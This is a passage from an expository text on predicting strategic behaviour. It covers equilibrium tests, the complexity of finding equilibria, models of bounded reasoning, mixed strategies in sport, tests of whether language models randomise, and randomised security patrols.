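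Denti and Ravid then suppose that the investors have to spend money or attention to get their information. Each investor's net payoff could then fall almost to 0.5. In the worst case, they always fund the worse project together, and each gets 1 before subtracting what they spent on information. An investor who knew nothing and always funded A would match the other's choice half the time and get 0.5 on average. The information is therefore worth 0.5 to each investor, and getting it could use up nearly all of that. However, Denti and Ravid show that for almost all games, this spending makes essentially no difference to the range of possible behaviour. A forecaster can therefore usually ignore where the players' information came from when predicting their choices, but not when predicting how well they will do.

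Koh (2023), in *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games*, applies this approach to where McDonald's and Burger King open restaurants in the United States. Koh assumes no rule for selecting among equilibria, but requires that neither chain would want to change its decision after seeing the other's. Some popular assumptions about what the chains know were too strong for any values of the model's parameters to fit the data. With no such assumptions, the range of possible values was too wide to be useful. Koh got informative results by assuming that McDonald's knows its own profits accurately while Burger King may know very little. The range was then at most 5% as large, by volume, as the one from Bayes correlated equilibrium under the same assumptions.

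### Testing for equilibrium without payoffs

An observer who doesn't know the payoffs can still test whether people are playing an equilibrium, by watching what they do as their options change. Sprumont (2000), in *On the testable implications of collective choice theories*, worked out what such an observer should see. Lee (2011), in *The Testable Implications of Zero-sum Games*, restates the result for two players. Their choices are consistent with pure equilibria of some game exactly when they meet two conditions:

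- *Persistence under contraction.* If the players choose a pair of actions from a larger set of options, they also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it. In addition, if only one player has more than one option, and some previously chosen action is still available, that player doesn't start choosing actions that they used to reject.
- *Persistence under expansion.* If the players choose the same pair of actions from two sets of options, they also choose it when the two sets are merged.

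Suppose the observer knows nothing about the supermarkets' profits but has seen that A stays out when B is already committed to a town, and that B opens when the planning authority bars A. Persistence under expansion then implies that "only B opens" is one of the possible outcomes when both are free to choose.

The conditions can also show that players are not in equilibrium. Suppose the two shopkeepers from the pricing game both charge the high price when they are free to choose, but B charges the low price whenever a regulation forces A to charge the high one. This violates persistence under contraction, because "both charge high" is still available but they no longer choose it. The observer can conclude that they aren't playing a Nash equilibrium of any one-off game with fixed preferences, and might suspect a cartel.

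Passing the test is weaker evidence. Sprumont shows that when two players choose exactly one pair of actions from each set, any behaviour that fits Nash equilibrium also fits a theory in which they cooperate, choosing outcomes where neither can gain without the other losing. The two theories attribute different preferences to the players.

Lee adds a condition that identifies zero-sum games. If the players sometimes choose one pair of actions and sometimes another from the same set, they must also sometimes choose the two pairs formed by swapping one player's action between them. If the observer sees "only A opens" and "only B opens" but never both or neither, the supermarkets fail this condition, and the observer can rule out a zero-sum game without seeing any payoffs.

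The test requires choices from every combination of option sets, though, which means 49 combinations if each player has three possible actions and more than a million if each has ten. It also covers only pure equilibria, so it can't be applied to matching pennies. When players choose from a continuous range, such as any price or quantity, *Testable Restrictions of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Continuous Domains* (Carvajal, 2004) finds that the hypothesis of equilibrium can be refuted in principle, but that the restrictions are so weak that researchers should expect their data to pass. Some related tests are also hard to compute. *The Empirical Implications of Rank in Bimatrix Games* (2013) reports a proof that it is *NP-hard* to decide whether a set of observations could be the only equilibria of some game, so no known method is fast for all large cases, and most computer scientists doubt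 that one exists.

### Equilibria that nobody can find

Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium doesn't provide a fast way to find one. A simple method for two players is to guess which options each might use and then check whether any probabilities over those options form an equilibrium. If each player has 50 options, there are about 10³⁰ combinations to check.

Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou showed in 2006 that probably no method can always find a Nash equilibrium quickly. They proved that the task is complete for a class of problems called *PPAD*, in which a solution always exists but finding it may mean following a very long path. "Complete" means that a fast method for finding equilibria would also give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Their proof covered games with three or more players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng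 soon extended it to two.

This is a problem for anyone who uses equilibrium to forecast. As the computer scientist Kamal Jain put it, "If your laptop cannot find it, neither can the market." This applies even if the players calculate nothing and adjust by trial and error, because a computer could simulate any process that always led them to equilibrium quickly, and so find the equilibrium itself.

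The objection is much weaker for small or simple games, because the result concerns the hardest cases. A person can find the equilibria of the supermarket game by hand, for example. Two-player zero-sum games are also easy to solve, even when fairly large, because linear programming, a standard technique, finds an equilibrium quickly. The objection seems strongest for large games with no special structure, where players have no obvious pattern to follow.

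The forecaster's task can be even harder than the players', because a game may have several equilibria and finding one isn't enough. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has more than one Nash equilibrium, or has one that gives every player at least a certain payoff. Forecasts based on correlated equilibrium largely avoid this difficulty, because the conditions for a correlated equilibrium are simple inequalities like the one for Ann and Bob. Linear programming can find the highest and lowest payoffs these inequalities allow. Koh uses the same technique to check which values fit the restaurant data.

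## Forecasting players who reason only a few steps

A forecaster who knows an agent's options, payoffs and beliefs still has to assume that the agent takes its best option. Experiments with unfamiliar games can test how often people do so. The clearest tests use games with only one equilibrium, which is easy to work out.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

In one such game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to two thirds of the average. Two thirds of the average can't exceed 66.7, so guessing higher is never better than guessing 66.7. If everyone drops those higher guesses, the limit falls to 44.4, and another round of elimination lowers it to 29.6. Continuing this way leads to everyone choosing zero, which is also the only Nash equilibrium.

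Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran this game with 67 students in four groups, for a prize of about $13. Nobody guessed zero. The average first guess was 36.7, so the best guess would have been about 25.

The guesses followed a pattern, though. If everyone guesses at random, the average is about 50, and someone who expects this should guess two thirds of 50, or 33.3. Someone who expects everybody else to guess 33.3 should guess 22.2. A player who takes *n* such steps guesses

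50 × (2/3)ⁿ.

Almost half of the guesses were between 30 and 37 or between 20 and 25, close to what one or two steps of reasoning would produce. At most one in ten players took three or more steps. The two ranges contain 14 of the 101 whole numbers, so predicting that guesses would fall within them would have scored about 0.35 on Selten's measure. Predicting that everyone would guess zero would have earned a slightly negative score.

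Most of these players may still have chosen their best option, given what they expected. About one in ten guessed more than 67, which is hard to defend, but 33 is a sensible guess for someone who expects an average of 50. The experiment mainly counts against the assumption that rationality is common knowledge. Anyone who relied on that assumption and guessed zero would have lost.

Three newspapers and magazines later ran the game as a contest, with prizes worth hundreds of dollars, and gave entrants at least a week to think. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compared the results.

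| Publication | Entries | Average guess | Winning guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Financial Times* (Britain) | 1,476 | 18.91 | 13 |
| *Expansión* (Spain) | 3,696 | 25.47 | 16.99 |
| *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* (Germany) | 2,728 | 22.08 | 14.7 |

The most popular guesses were again near 33 and 22, but this time about 13% of readers chose the equilibrium. In groups of economists, game theorists and game theory students, between 20% and 40% chose it.

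Nagel and colleagues sampled 50 *Spektrum* readers who had explained in their comments why the reasoning leads to the equilibrium of zero. Of these, 29 guessed a higher number because they doubted that everyone else would reason that far. They were right, but most of them still guessed below 10, which was too low to win.

Readers who first tried the game on other people did better. One *Spektrum* reader ran it on the internet with 150 players, found that 14.81 won, and sent in 14.2, just short of the winning 14.7. Of the 21 readers who reported running a trial, about half guessed between 12 and 17, compared with 14% of all entrants. Watching a few dozen people play this game seems to prepare a player better than solving it does.

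### What changes with repetition

Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw all the guesses after each one. The median guess fell from between 28 and 35 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the fourth, mainly because players reasoned from the previous round's average, which kept falling, instead of from 50. Nagel found little sign that they learned to reason further ahead. When depth is measured from that average, two steps remained the most common in every round.

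Nagel suggested a simpler explanation, that players who had guessed too high, relative to the previous average, cut their next guess more sharply, and those who had guessed too low cut it less. About 73% of the changes fitted this rule.

In another version, the target was four thirds of the average, so everyone guessing 100 was an equilibrium. By the fourth round, 68% of players guessed exactly 100. From the second round on, 100 was the best guess, whereas in the two-thirds game the best guess fell each time players lowered their guesses. Equilibrium may therefore be a reasonable forecast for experienced players whose best option stays the same, even if it is a poor forecast of their first attempt.

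### Three models and one example

Researchers have turned these observations into models that apply to any game with a payoff table. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) includes the following game, in which two players each choose X, Y or Z. The table gives one player's payoffs, and the other player's are the mirror image.

| | Other chooses X | Other chooses Y | Other chooses Z | Average |
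|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Choose X** | 40 | 10 | 70 | 40 |
| **Choose Y** | 20 | 80 | 0 | 33.3 |
| **Choose Z** | 30 | 100 | 60 | 63.3 |

Z is better than Y whatever the other player does. Once Y is eliminated, X is better than Z, so only X remains and both players get 40.

In the *level-k* model, players differ in how many steps they reason. A level-0 player chooses at random, and each higher level plays a best response to the level just below. If *sₖ* is the strategy of a level-*k* player and BR means "best response to", then

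*sₖ* = BR(*sₖ*₋₁).

A level-1 player expects random choices and picks Z, which has the highest average payoff. A level-2 player expects Z, so they pick X, which brings 70 instead of 60. Higher levels also pick X. Forecasting a group requires knowing the share of players at each level. If 40% are level 0, 40% level 1 and 20% level 2, then Z is the most likely choice, at 53%.

The *cognitive hierarchy* model changes what the higher levels expect. A level-2 player knows that some people are level 0 and others level 1, and responds to the mixture. If *f*(*j*) is the share of players at level *j*, a level-*k* player gives each lower level the probability

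*f*(*j*) / [*f*(0) + … + *f*(*k* − 1)].

With the same shares as before, a level-2 player expects the two lower levels to be equally common. X brings an average of 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 70 = 55, while Z brings 0.5 × 63.3 + 0.5 × 60 = 61.7. The level-2 player now picks Z. X would be better only if more than 70% of the lower-level players were level 1.

The usual version of this model takes the shares from a Poisson distribution, which has a single parameter *τ*, the average level:

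*f*(*k*) = e^(−*τ*) *τ*ᵏ / *k*!

The shares in the example are what this formula gives for *τ* = 1 if nobody goes beyond level 2.

The third model, *quantal response*, allows for mistakes, and makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. If *u*(*a*) is the expected payoff of option *a*, the probability of choosing it is

*P*(*a*) = exp[*λu*(*a*)] / Σ exp[*λu*(*b*)],

where the sum covers every available option *b*. The parameter *λ* measures how sensitive players are to payoffs. At zero they choose at random, and as it grows they approach a perfect best response. With *λ* = 0.05, a player who expects random choices picks Z 65% of the time, X 20% and Y 15%.

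A *quantal response equilibrium* also assumes that players correctly anticipate each other's choices, including their mistakes. The models all start from the same table but give very different forecasts for the example.

| Forecast | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Level-k | 33% | 13% | 53% |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 13% | 13% | 73% |
| Quantal response equilibrium, *λ* = 0.05 | 47% | 9% | 44% |

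### Predicting first-time play

In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) compared such models on 13,863 choices from ten earlier studies, covering 142 two-player games. They fitted each model's parameters to nine tenths of the games, tested it on the rest, and scored it by the probability it gave to the choices people made.

Nash equilibrium fails this test. In 82% of the games, at least one person made a choice that every equilibrium ruled out, and one such choice makes the probability of the whole data set zero. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore assumed that players sometimes choose at random. Even then, equilibrium predicted worse than every behavioural model on all but two of the ten data sets. One of the two exceptions came from an experiment with finance and accounting students near the end of their degrees.

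The best of the published models was *quantal level-k*, in which players reason a limited number of steps and also make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lose them more. Neither idea alone predicted reliably better than the other, which suggests that they describe different aspects of people's behaviour. Wright and Leyton-Brown then built a *quantal cognitive hierarchy* model, which had fewer parameters and predicted even better.

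In one of the ten studies, Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt collected ten games in which people behaved roughly as Nash equilibrium predicts, and ten slight variations on them in which people did not. A forecaster who had tested equilibrium only on the original games would have been far too confident in its predictions for the variations.

### What the simplest players do

The inventors of the Poisson model had recommended an average level of 1.5. Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated it at between 0.51 and 0.59. By the Poisson formula, that would make 55% to 60% of people level 0, compared with 22% at the recommended value. It seems unlikely that more than half the people in these experiments chose at random. More plausibly, many had reasons the model didn't include, so their choices were classed as random.

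In *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) looked for better descriptions of level-0 players. The description matters because players at every higher level respond to level 0, directly or indirectly. If level-0 players in the example follow maximin instead of choosing at random, they pick Z, whose worst payoff is 30. A level-1 player should then pick X rather than Z.

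Chui, Hartline and Wright (2023), in *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, used a level-0 player who mixes several simple rules. The rules favour the option with the highest possible payoff, the best worst case, the fairest possible outcome or the largest possible total for both players, and the player sometimes chooses at random. The rule about totals could explain why someone would pick Y in the example, although Y is dominated, because two players who both pick Y get 80 each, the largest total in the table.

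In their experiment with three-option games, this richer level 0 produced most of the improvement in prediction, and the choice of model for the higher levels mattered less. Chui and colleagues also used people's choices to estimate payoffs that the researchers had hidden from the models, and Nash equilibrium was the worst model for this too. An analyst who assumes equilibrium in a new market may therefore misjudge what the firms want as well as what they will do.

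A more complicated level-0 rule might contain hidden reasoning about the other player. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020) proved in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* that this can't happen if the rule first reduces each outcome to a single number and then uses only those numbers, as all four rules above do.

### How much there is to predict

A model that is wrong half the time may be poor, or it may be close to the best that anyone could do. Fudenberg and colleagues separate these cases with a measure they call *completeness*. It compares the model's error with that of a naive forecast and with the lowest error achievable from the same information:

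completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest error).

They applied it to 23,137 choices that Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang had assembled from 486 games in which each player had three options. The naive forecast was a random guess, which is wrong two thirds of the time. To estimate the lowest possible error, they predicted that people would do whatever most others had done in the same game.

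In the 359 games where no option dominated another, the cognitive hierarchy was wrong 49% of the time and the best possible forecast was wrong 41% of the time. The model's completeness was therefore about (0.66 − 0.49) / (0.66 − 0.41), or 68%. A better theory could still improve the forecast, but to predict an individual's choice in these games correctly much more than 59% of the time, a forecaster would need to know something about the person as well as the payoff table.

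Completeness also depends heavily on which games the researchers include. In 175 games where one option had a much higher average payoff than the others, the cognitive hierarchy model was wrong only 28% of the time and was 97% complete. In the games where the researchers compared the model with the naive forecast, its top prediction was always the level-1 option. A forecaster could have made the same predictions without the model by averaging the payoffs in each row of the table and picking the row with the highest average.

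Fudenberg and Liang looked for games where this shortcut fails. Of their 486 games, 200 came from an algorithm that searched for payoffs likely to make level-1 forecasts perform badly. They then used machine learning to build a model based on a *decision tree*, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the game. According to Chui and colleagues, this model predicted the most common choice in each game better than earlier economic models did.

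### Learning from thousands of games

In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) generated a much larger sample of 2,416 games, each with two options per player, and recorded 93,460 choices by 4,673 people in the United States. Each person played 20 different games against changing opponents and learned nothing about the results until the end.

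They trained a neural network to predict, from the eight payoffs in a game, what share of people would choose each option, and used its accuracy as the 100% mark for completeness. Nash equilibrium reached 24%, and a model with one step of reasoning, quantal response and risk aversion reached 82%. A more accurate network would lower both scores. They aren't comparable with the 68% above, because the games and the benchmark are different.

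To find out what the simpler models lacked, Zhu and colleagues let neural networks adjust the models' parameters from game to game. Completeness rose to 97% when the networks could vary the depth of reasoning, the player's own errors and the errors the player expected from others, and was still 96% with the depth fixed at two steps. So people seem to make more mistakes in some games than in others, and this explains more of their behaviour than differences in how far ahead they think.

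Players made more mistakes when equilibrium took more steps to reach, the options involved awkward trade-offs, or the two players' payoffs were very unequal. Zhu and colleagues combined these and other features into a complexity index and tested it on 500 new games with about 1,000 new people. Players took longer over the more complex games and were less sure of their choices, though both correlations were weak (0.23 and 0.24).

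A forecaster can calculate this index from the payoff table alone, so in that limited sense the options show how reliably people will choose the best one. But the weight of each feature in the index comes from people's earlier choices.

### New games and new players

All of these models need the payoff table. Zhu and colleagues' network takes exactly eight numbers, so it can't make a forecast if one of them is missing or a player has a third option. When nobody can write down the payoffs, a forecaster has to use other methods, such as asking people to act out the roles. Very large games can also make the calculations impractical. Wright and Leyton-Brown left out one data set for this reason, because its players had between 200 and 800 options each.

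The tests on new games are also less demanding than they sound, because Zhu and colleagues made their 500 new games with the same procedure as the original ones. Every payoff was a gain of between 1 and 50 cents, and every game had an equilibrium in pure strategies. The data therefore include no games like matching pennies, where people's failures to randomise would matter.

Quantal response is especially hard to apply to higher stakes, because multiplying every payoff by 100 changes the forecast unless *λ* changes too. Wright and Leyton-Brown had to convert all their payoffs to cents before pooling the studies. A forecaster who took a *λ* from an experiment with payoffs of a few cents and applied it to a merger worth millions would predict almost no mistakes, but these experiments don't show that executives are that accurate.

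The models predict people better than equilibrium does because they use information about how people have behaved before. The same payoff table can therefore support opposite forecasts. In the example, the level-k model makes Z the most likely choice if 40% of players are level 0, 40% level 1 and 20% level 2. If the shares are 10%, 10% and 80%, as they might be among game theorists, it predicts that players will choose X 83% of the time. A forecaster can't tell from the payoffs which group the players belong to. For an agent with no track record, the forecaster has to use shares estimated from other people's behaviour and assume that the agent reasons as they do.

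## Randomised choices

The fifth premise of a forecast from options is that exactly one option is best for the agent. This premise fails in matching pennies and in many other contests where one side gains by guessing what the other will do, so a good player may choose at random.

### Penalty kicks

A football penalty reaches the goal in about 0.3 seconds, too fast for the goalkeeper to wait and see where the ball is going, so the kicker and the goalkeeper have to choose a side at the same moment. For *Professionals play minimax*, Palacios-Huerta (2003) collected 1,417 penalties from professional matches, mostly in Spain, Italy and England. He distinguished each kicker's natural side from the weaker side, and counted the few shots down the middle as natural. A right-footed kicker's natural side is the goalkeeper's right. The table shows the percentage of penalties scored.

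| | Goalkeeper dives to kicker's weaker side | Goalkeeper dives to kicker's natural side |
|---|---|---|
| **Shot to weaker side** | 58.30 | 94.97 |
| **Shot to natural side** | 92.91 | 69.92 |

A kicker who always shot to his natural side would score 69.92% of the time once goalkeepers noticed, and no other pure strategy guarantees him more. If a goalkeeper always dived the same way, a kicker who knew this could score at least 92.91% of the time. As at Avranches, the cautious choices are not stable, and the scoring rates that the two sides can guarantee are far apart.

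Mixed strategies close this gap. If the kicker shoots to his weaker side with probability *k*, his scoring rate is

58.30*k* + 92.91(1 − *k*) = 92.91 − 34.61*k*

when the goalkeeper dives to that side, and

94.97*k* + 69.92(1 − *k*) = 69.92 + 25.05*k*

when the goalkeeper dives to the other. The first rate falls as *k* rises and the second goes up, so the kicker's worst case is best where they are equal. That happens at *k* = 22.99/59.66, or 38.5%, and he then scores 79.6% of the time whichever way the goalkeeper dives.

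The goalkeeper's calculation is similar. If he dives to the kicker's weaker side with probability *g*, the kicker's two options are equally good when

94.97 − 36.67*g* = 69.92 + 22.99*g*,

which gives *g* = 25.05/59.66, or 42.0%. This holds the kicker to 79.6%, exactly the rate that the kicker can guarantee.

Von Neumann's *minimax theorem* of 1928 shows that the two guarantees always meet in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options. If *aᵢⱼ* is the first player's payoff, and the players choose their options with probabilities *pᵢ* and *qⱼ*, then

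max*ₚ* min*_q* Σ *pᵢqⱼaᵢⱼ* = min*_q* max*ₚ* Σ *pᵢqⱼaᵢⱼ*.

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee on average, and the right side is the lowest average the second player can hold the first to. A player who mixes in this way can tell the opponent the probabilities without losing anything, as long as the opponent can't find out the next choice.

The calculation predicts what professionals do remarkably well.

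| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| **Kicker shoots to weaker side** | 38.54% | 39.98% |
| **Goalkeeper dives to that side** | 41.99% | 42.31% |

The prediction needed the scoring rates, which came from the same penalties. A forecaster who knew only the rules of football could not have made it. The figures are also averages over very different players. Among the 22 kickers who took at least 30 penalties, the share of shots to the weaker side ranged from 19% to 55%.

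Palacios-Huerta therefore also tested individual players. If goalkeepers mix correctly, a kicker should score equally often on both sides. If kickers mix correctly, a goalkeeper should save equally often whichever side he chooses. Only three of the 42 players had success rates that differed significantly between sides, when chance alone would produce about two. The players also did not seem to follow a pattern from one penalty to the next.

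A forecaster who knows all this still can't predict the next penalty reliably. Always predicting the natural side would be right about 60% of the time. But over a thousand independent penalties by typical kickers, the share of shots to the weaker side should be within about three percentage points of the predicted 38.5% in 95% of such samples.

### The opponent's payoffs

The kicker chose *k* to make the goalkeeper's two options equally good, so improving a shot can, surprisingly, lead him to use it less. Suppose he practises until he never misses his weaker side when the goalkeeper dives the other way, which raises 94.97 in the table to 100. In the new equilibrium he shoots there less often, 35.5% of the time, because the goalkeeper now guards that side 46.5% of the time. The practice still helps him, and he scores 80.6% of his penalties overall.

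The point is clearer in a game where one player's payoffs can change without affecting the other's, as in one of Goeree and Holt's pairs of experiments. The payoffs below are simplified, with the row player's listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Both players mix fifty-fifty in equilibrium. Now raise the row player's payoff for Top and Left from 2 to 8. The row player must still mix fifty-fifty, because that is what keeps the column player indifferent, and the column player's payoffs haven't changed. The column player has to choose Left with a probability *q* that satisfies

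8*q* + (1 − *q*) = *q* + 2(1 − *q*),

so *q* falls from 1/2 to 1/8.

In the experiment, 96% of row players chose Top. The column players chose Left 16% of the time, which was much closer to the theory. At that frequency, Top earned an average of 2.12 and Bottom 1.84, so Top was the better choice for row players. The few column players who chose Left earned less on average than they would have by choosing Right.

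A forecaster needs to know the payoffs of an agent's opponent to predict how the agent will randomise in a mixed equilibrium, but inexperienced players may choose according to their own payoffs instead.

### Randomness that isn't random

When the goalkeeper mixes with the equilibrium probabilities, the kicker scores 79.6% of the time with any mixture, including always shooting to the same side. The kicker therefore gains nothing by keeping to the equilibrium probabilities. Shachat, Swarthout and Wei point out that this leaves it unclear whether a mixed equilibrium is self-enforcing when real people make the decisions.

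The economist John Harsanyi offered an answer in 1973 that is now called *purification*. He supposed that each player's payoffs vary slightly from one occasion to the next, in ways that only that player can see. A kicker might have a sore ankle, or have hit the left corner well in training. The kicker has one best option each time and takes it, but his choices look random to everyone else.

Suppose the kicker's private feeling about shooting to his weaker side is worth anything from −1 to +1 percentage points of scoring probability, with every value equally likely, and the goalkeeper has a similar private feeling about diving there. In equilibrium, the kicker shoots to his weaker side whenever the feeling is worth more than about 0.23 points, which happens 38.3% of the time. The goalkeeper dives there 42.4% of the time. These frequencies are almost the same as before, although neither player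 is randomising. They get closer as the private variation shrinks, and Harsanyi proved that almost every game has this property.

On this account the fifth premise is true after all, because the kicker has a single best option. The second premise, that the forecaster knows how the agent ranks the outcomes, is false, because the ranking depends on a difference too small for anyone but the kicker to measure. A forecaster who knew about that difference could in principle predict the single kick. But a goalkeeper who knew about the sore ankle would dive accordingly, and a kicker who realised this would no longer want to choose the side the ankle favours.

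Purification also explains why players would use the equilibrium frequencies without calculating them, but not how they find the right thresholds, which they must do through reasoning or experience.

### Students in the laboratory

Barry O'Neill designed a card game in 1987 to test the theory without measuring how much people value money. Each player holds a joker and three number cards, and both show one card at the same time. The first player wins if both show jokers or if they show different numbers, and the second player wins otherwise. Since there are only two results, the test only has to assume that each player prefers winning.

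If the second player shows each number with probability *x*, the first player wins with probability 1 − 3*x* by showing the joker and 2*x* by showing a number. These probabilities are equal at *x* = 0.2, so the second player should show the joker 40% of the time and each number 20%. The first player should use the same mixture.

O'Neill had 25 pairs of people play 105 rounds each. The combined frequencies of their choices were close to the prediction, which he took as support for the theory. In 1990, James Brown and Robert Rosenthal reanalysed the data and found that individual players departed from the equilibrium and that their choices depended on earlier rounds. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, applied a more powerful test to the same data and firmly rejected the hypothesis that players won equally often with the joker and with a number. A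 forecast can therefore accurately predict a group's combined choices even though it describes few of the people in the group.

Students may lack practice at randomising. In *Experientia Docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) had professional footballers and students play a laboratory game with the same structure as a penalty kick. The footballers played very close to equilibrium, unlike the students. But Levitt, List and Reiley could not reproduce the result, and concluded that professionals probably can't transfer their skill at randomising from the field to an unfamiliar setting. A forecaster therefore can't safely assume that an agent who randomises well in one contest will do so in another.

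### Professionals at work

In 2001, Mark Walker and John Wooders analysed about 3,000 serves from ten men's championship tennis matches. Servers won about as often serving to the receiver's left as to the right, as equilibrium requires, but they switched sides too often for their choices to be random. People who try to produce a random sequence usually make this mistake, because long runs of the same choice don't look random to them.

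Gauriot and colleagues repeated the test with 465,262 serves from 3,172 matches, recorded by the ball-tracking system that officials use to check line calls. On men's first serves from the right-hand side of the court, the server won 65.0% of points after serving left and 64.7% after serving right. The men's results were consistent with equal win rates even in a sample this large.

The women's results fitted the prediction of equal win rates less well than the men's. The test has a random element, so the researchers ran it 10,000 times on the same data. For first serves, it rejected equal win rates in 45% of runs for women and in only one run for men. The receiver makes the server's two options equally good by guarding each side the right amount. When the researchers separated receivers by ranking, the higher-ranked women passed the test and the lower-ranked women clearly failed it.

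Both men and women switched sides too often. For a player who serves to each side half the time, the estimates imply that the probability of a serve to the right being followed by another is 0.42 for men and 0.34 for women. Always predicting a switch would be right about 58% of the time for men and 66% for women. Higher-ranked men switched less predictably than lower-ranked men, but ranking made no clear difference among women.

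Switching the direction of the serve can be the right choice. If a receiver finds it easier to return a serve that lands in the same spot as the previous one, the payoffs change after every serve, and so does the best mixture. The standard test assumes that the payoffs stay the same.

In *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, Kovash and Levitt (2009) reported larger failures in two American sports. They examined more than three million baseball pitches and 127,885 American football plays, in which the attacking team chooses whether to run with the ball or pass it. In equilibrium, the different pitches should work equally well, and so should running and passing.

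Pitchers threw too many fastballs. Batters did better against them than against other pitches, even with the same pitcher and batter at the same stage of their contest. In football, a pass was worth about 0.075 points more than a run, so teams should have passed more often or defences should have guarded better against passes. Passing had an even larger advantage in the first half, so the gap doesn't seem to come from teams running to use up time when they are ahead late in the game.

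Teams in both sports also switched between options too often. A football team was about 10 percentage points less likely to pass if it had just passed. The difference was 14.5 percentage points after an unsuccessful play and 2.5 after a successful one. Kovash and Levitt estimated that a defence could allow about one point fewer a game by using this pattern, which would add roughly half a win a season. The estimate relies on their assumptions about how much a defence gains from knowing what play is coming.

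Kovash and Levitt suspected that earlier field studies had supported equilibrium because their samples were too small to reveal modest errors. This is a fair criticism of the penalty data, but sample size can't be the whole explanation, because men's win rates in tennis were still consistent with equilibrium in a sample of more than 300,000 serves. Perhaps it is easier to learn from a serve, which succeeds or fails within seconds, than from a choice of play whose value depends on the rest of the game.

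Equilibrium frequencies are a good first estimate of how often experts in a familiar contest will choose each option. The most useful correction is to expect them to switch between options slightly more often than they would by chance.

### Language models

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six language models, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, on the game with Top and Bottom. When the models reasoned before answering and the large payoff was 8, they chose Top between 95% and 99.7% of the time, much like Goeree and Holt's human players. They favoured Top this strongly even though a language model picks each word at random from a set of probabilities, which might seem to make it well suited to mixed strategies.

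Many of the models' written answers contained the correct equilibrium. In all 16 answers that Foster sampled from Google's Gemma 4, the model worked out the probabilities and then gave a reason for choosing one action. In one answer, it wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, but chose Top because it had to pick something.

In the version with even payoffs, Gemma 4 always chose the action that the prompt listed first, across all 1,440 of its answers as the row player. Foster had listed each action first equally often, so Gemma 4 chose each one half the time overall, which looks like perfect mixing. A forecaster could have predicted every choice from the prompts, but would have thought the choices unpredictable from the totals alone.

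Foster also removed the game and told the models which probabilities to use. When these were unequal, the models that reasoned first almost always chose the likelier action, so models told to choose an action 75% of the time chose it nearly 100% of the time. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, had also found that models struggle to follow stated probabilities. When the probabilities were even and the models were shown their earlier choices, most of them alternated. Gemma 4 chose each action exactly five times in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences, whereas ten tosses of a fair coin split evenly only about a quarter of the time.

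Training may contribute to the problem. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with models trained further to behave as users want. The further training seemed to make models easier for a simple opponent to exploit in games such as rock-paper-scissors.

Models given a source of random numbers can largely follow stated probabilities. All six that Foster tested came close to the targets. In the game, however, they could decide whether to use the numbers, and Gemma 4 used them in only 7% of its decisions when the payoffs were uneven. An opponent who learned the models' habits could still earn about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six. Against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

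A model can also randomise its choices without an outside tool. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes a method in which a model writes a string of random characters and then derives its choice from it. This allowed a model to defend itself at rock-paper-scissors against ten strong programs that could see every earlier move.

Choosing predictably isn't always an error, either. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) reports that strong models stopped randomising against weaker opponents and exploited those opponents' patterns. That is the best response to a predictable player, though it gives up the protection of randomising. A model's predictability therefore depends on its prompt, tools and opponent as well as the payoffs, and a forecaster would need to know all of them.

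### Patrols that attackers can study

Security forces have used mixed strategies deliberately. In 2007, the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR, from Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California, to randomise road checkpoints and dog patrols. The program treats the problem as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding. The defender commits to probabilities, which the attacker can learn by watching the airport for weeks, but the attacker can't know where the patrol will be on a particular day.

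Suppose one patrol has to protect two terminals. An attacker gains 4 from an unguarded attack on terminal A and 2 from one on terminal B, and loses 2 if the patrol is there. Let *p* be the probability that the patrol is at A. The attacker expects

4(1 − *p*) − 2*p* = 4 − 6*p*

from attacking A, and

2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2

from attacking B. These are equal at *p* = 0.6. If the patrol is at A slightly more often than that, the attacker's only best option is B.

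Now suppose that an unguarded attack would cost the defender 10 at A and 2 at B, while a foiled attack costs nothing. The defender would prefer an attack on B, and can induce one by guarding A 61% of the time. B is then unguarded 61% of the time, so the expected cost is 0.61 × 2 = 1.22. Guarding A all the time would cost 2. If the players chose simultaneously, the expected cost in equilibrium would be 1.67, so the defender gains from letting the attacker learn the probabilities.

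The defender randomises its patrols but forecasts a single target for the attacker. Commitment has restored the fifth premise for the attacker, and the forecast now depends on the other premises. The defender has to know what the attacker values, and the attacker has to observe the patrol probabilities accurately and choose the better target. An attacker who thinks the patrol is at A only 58% of the time will attack A, and the defender's expected loss will be 3.9.

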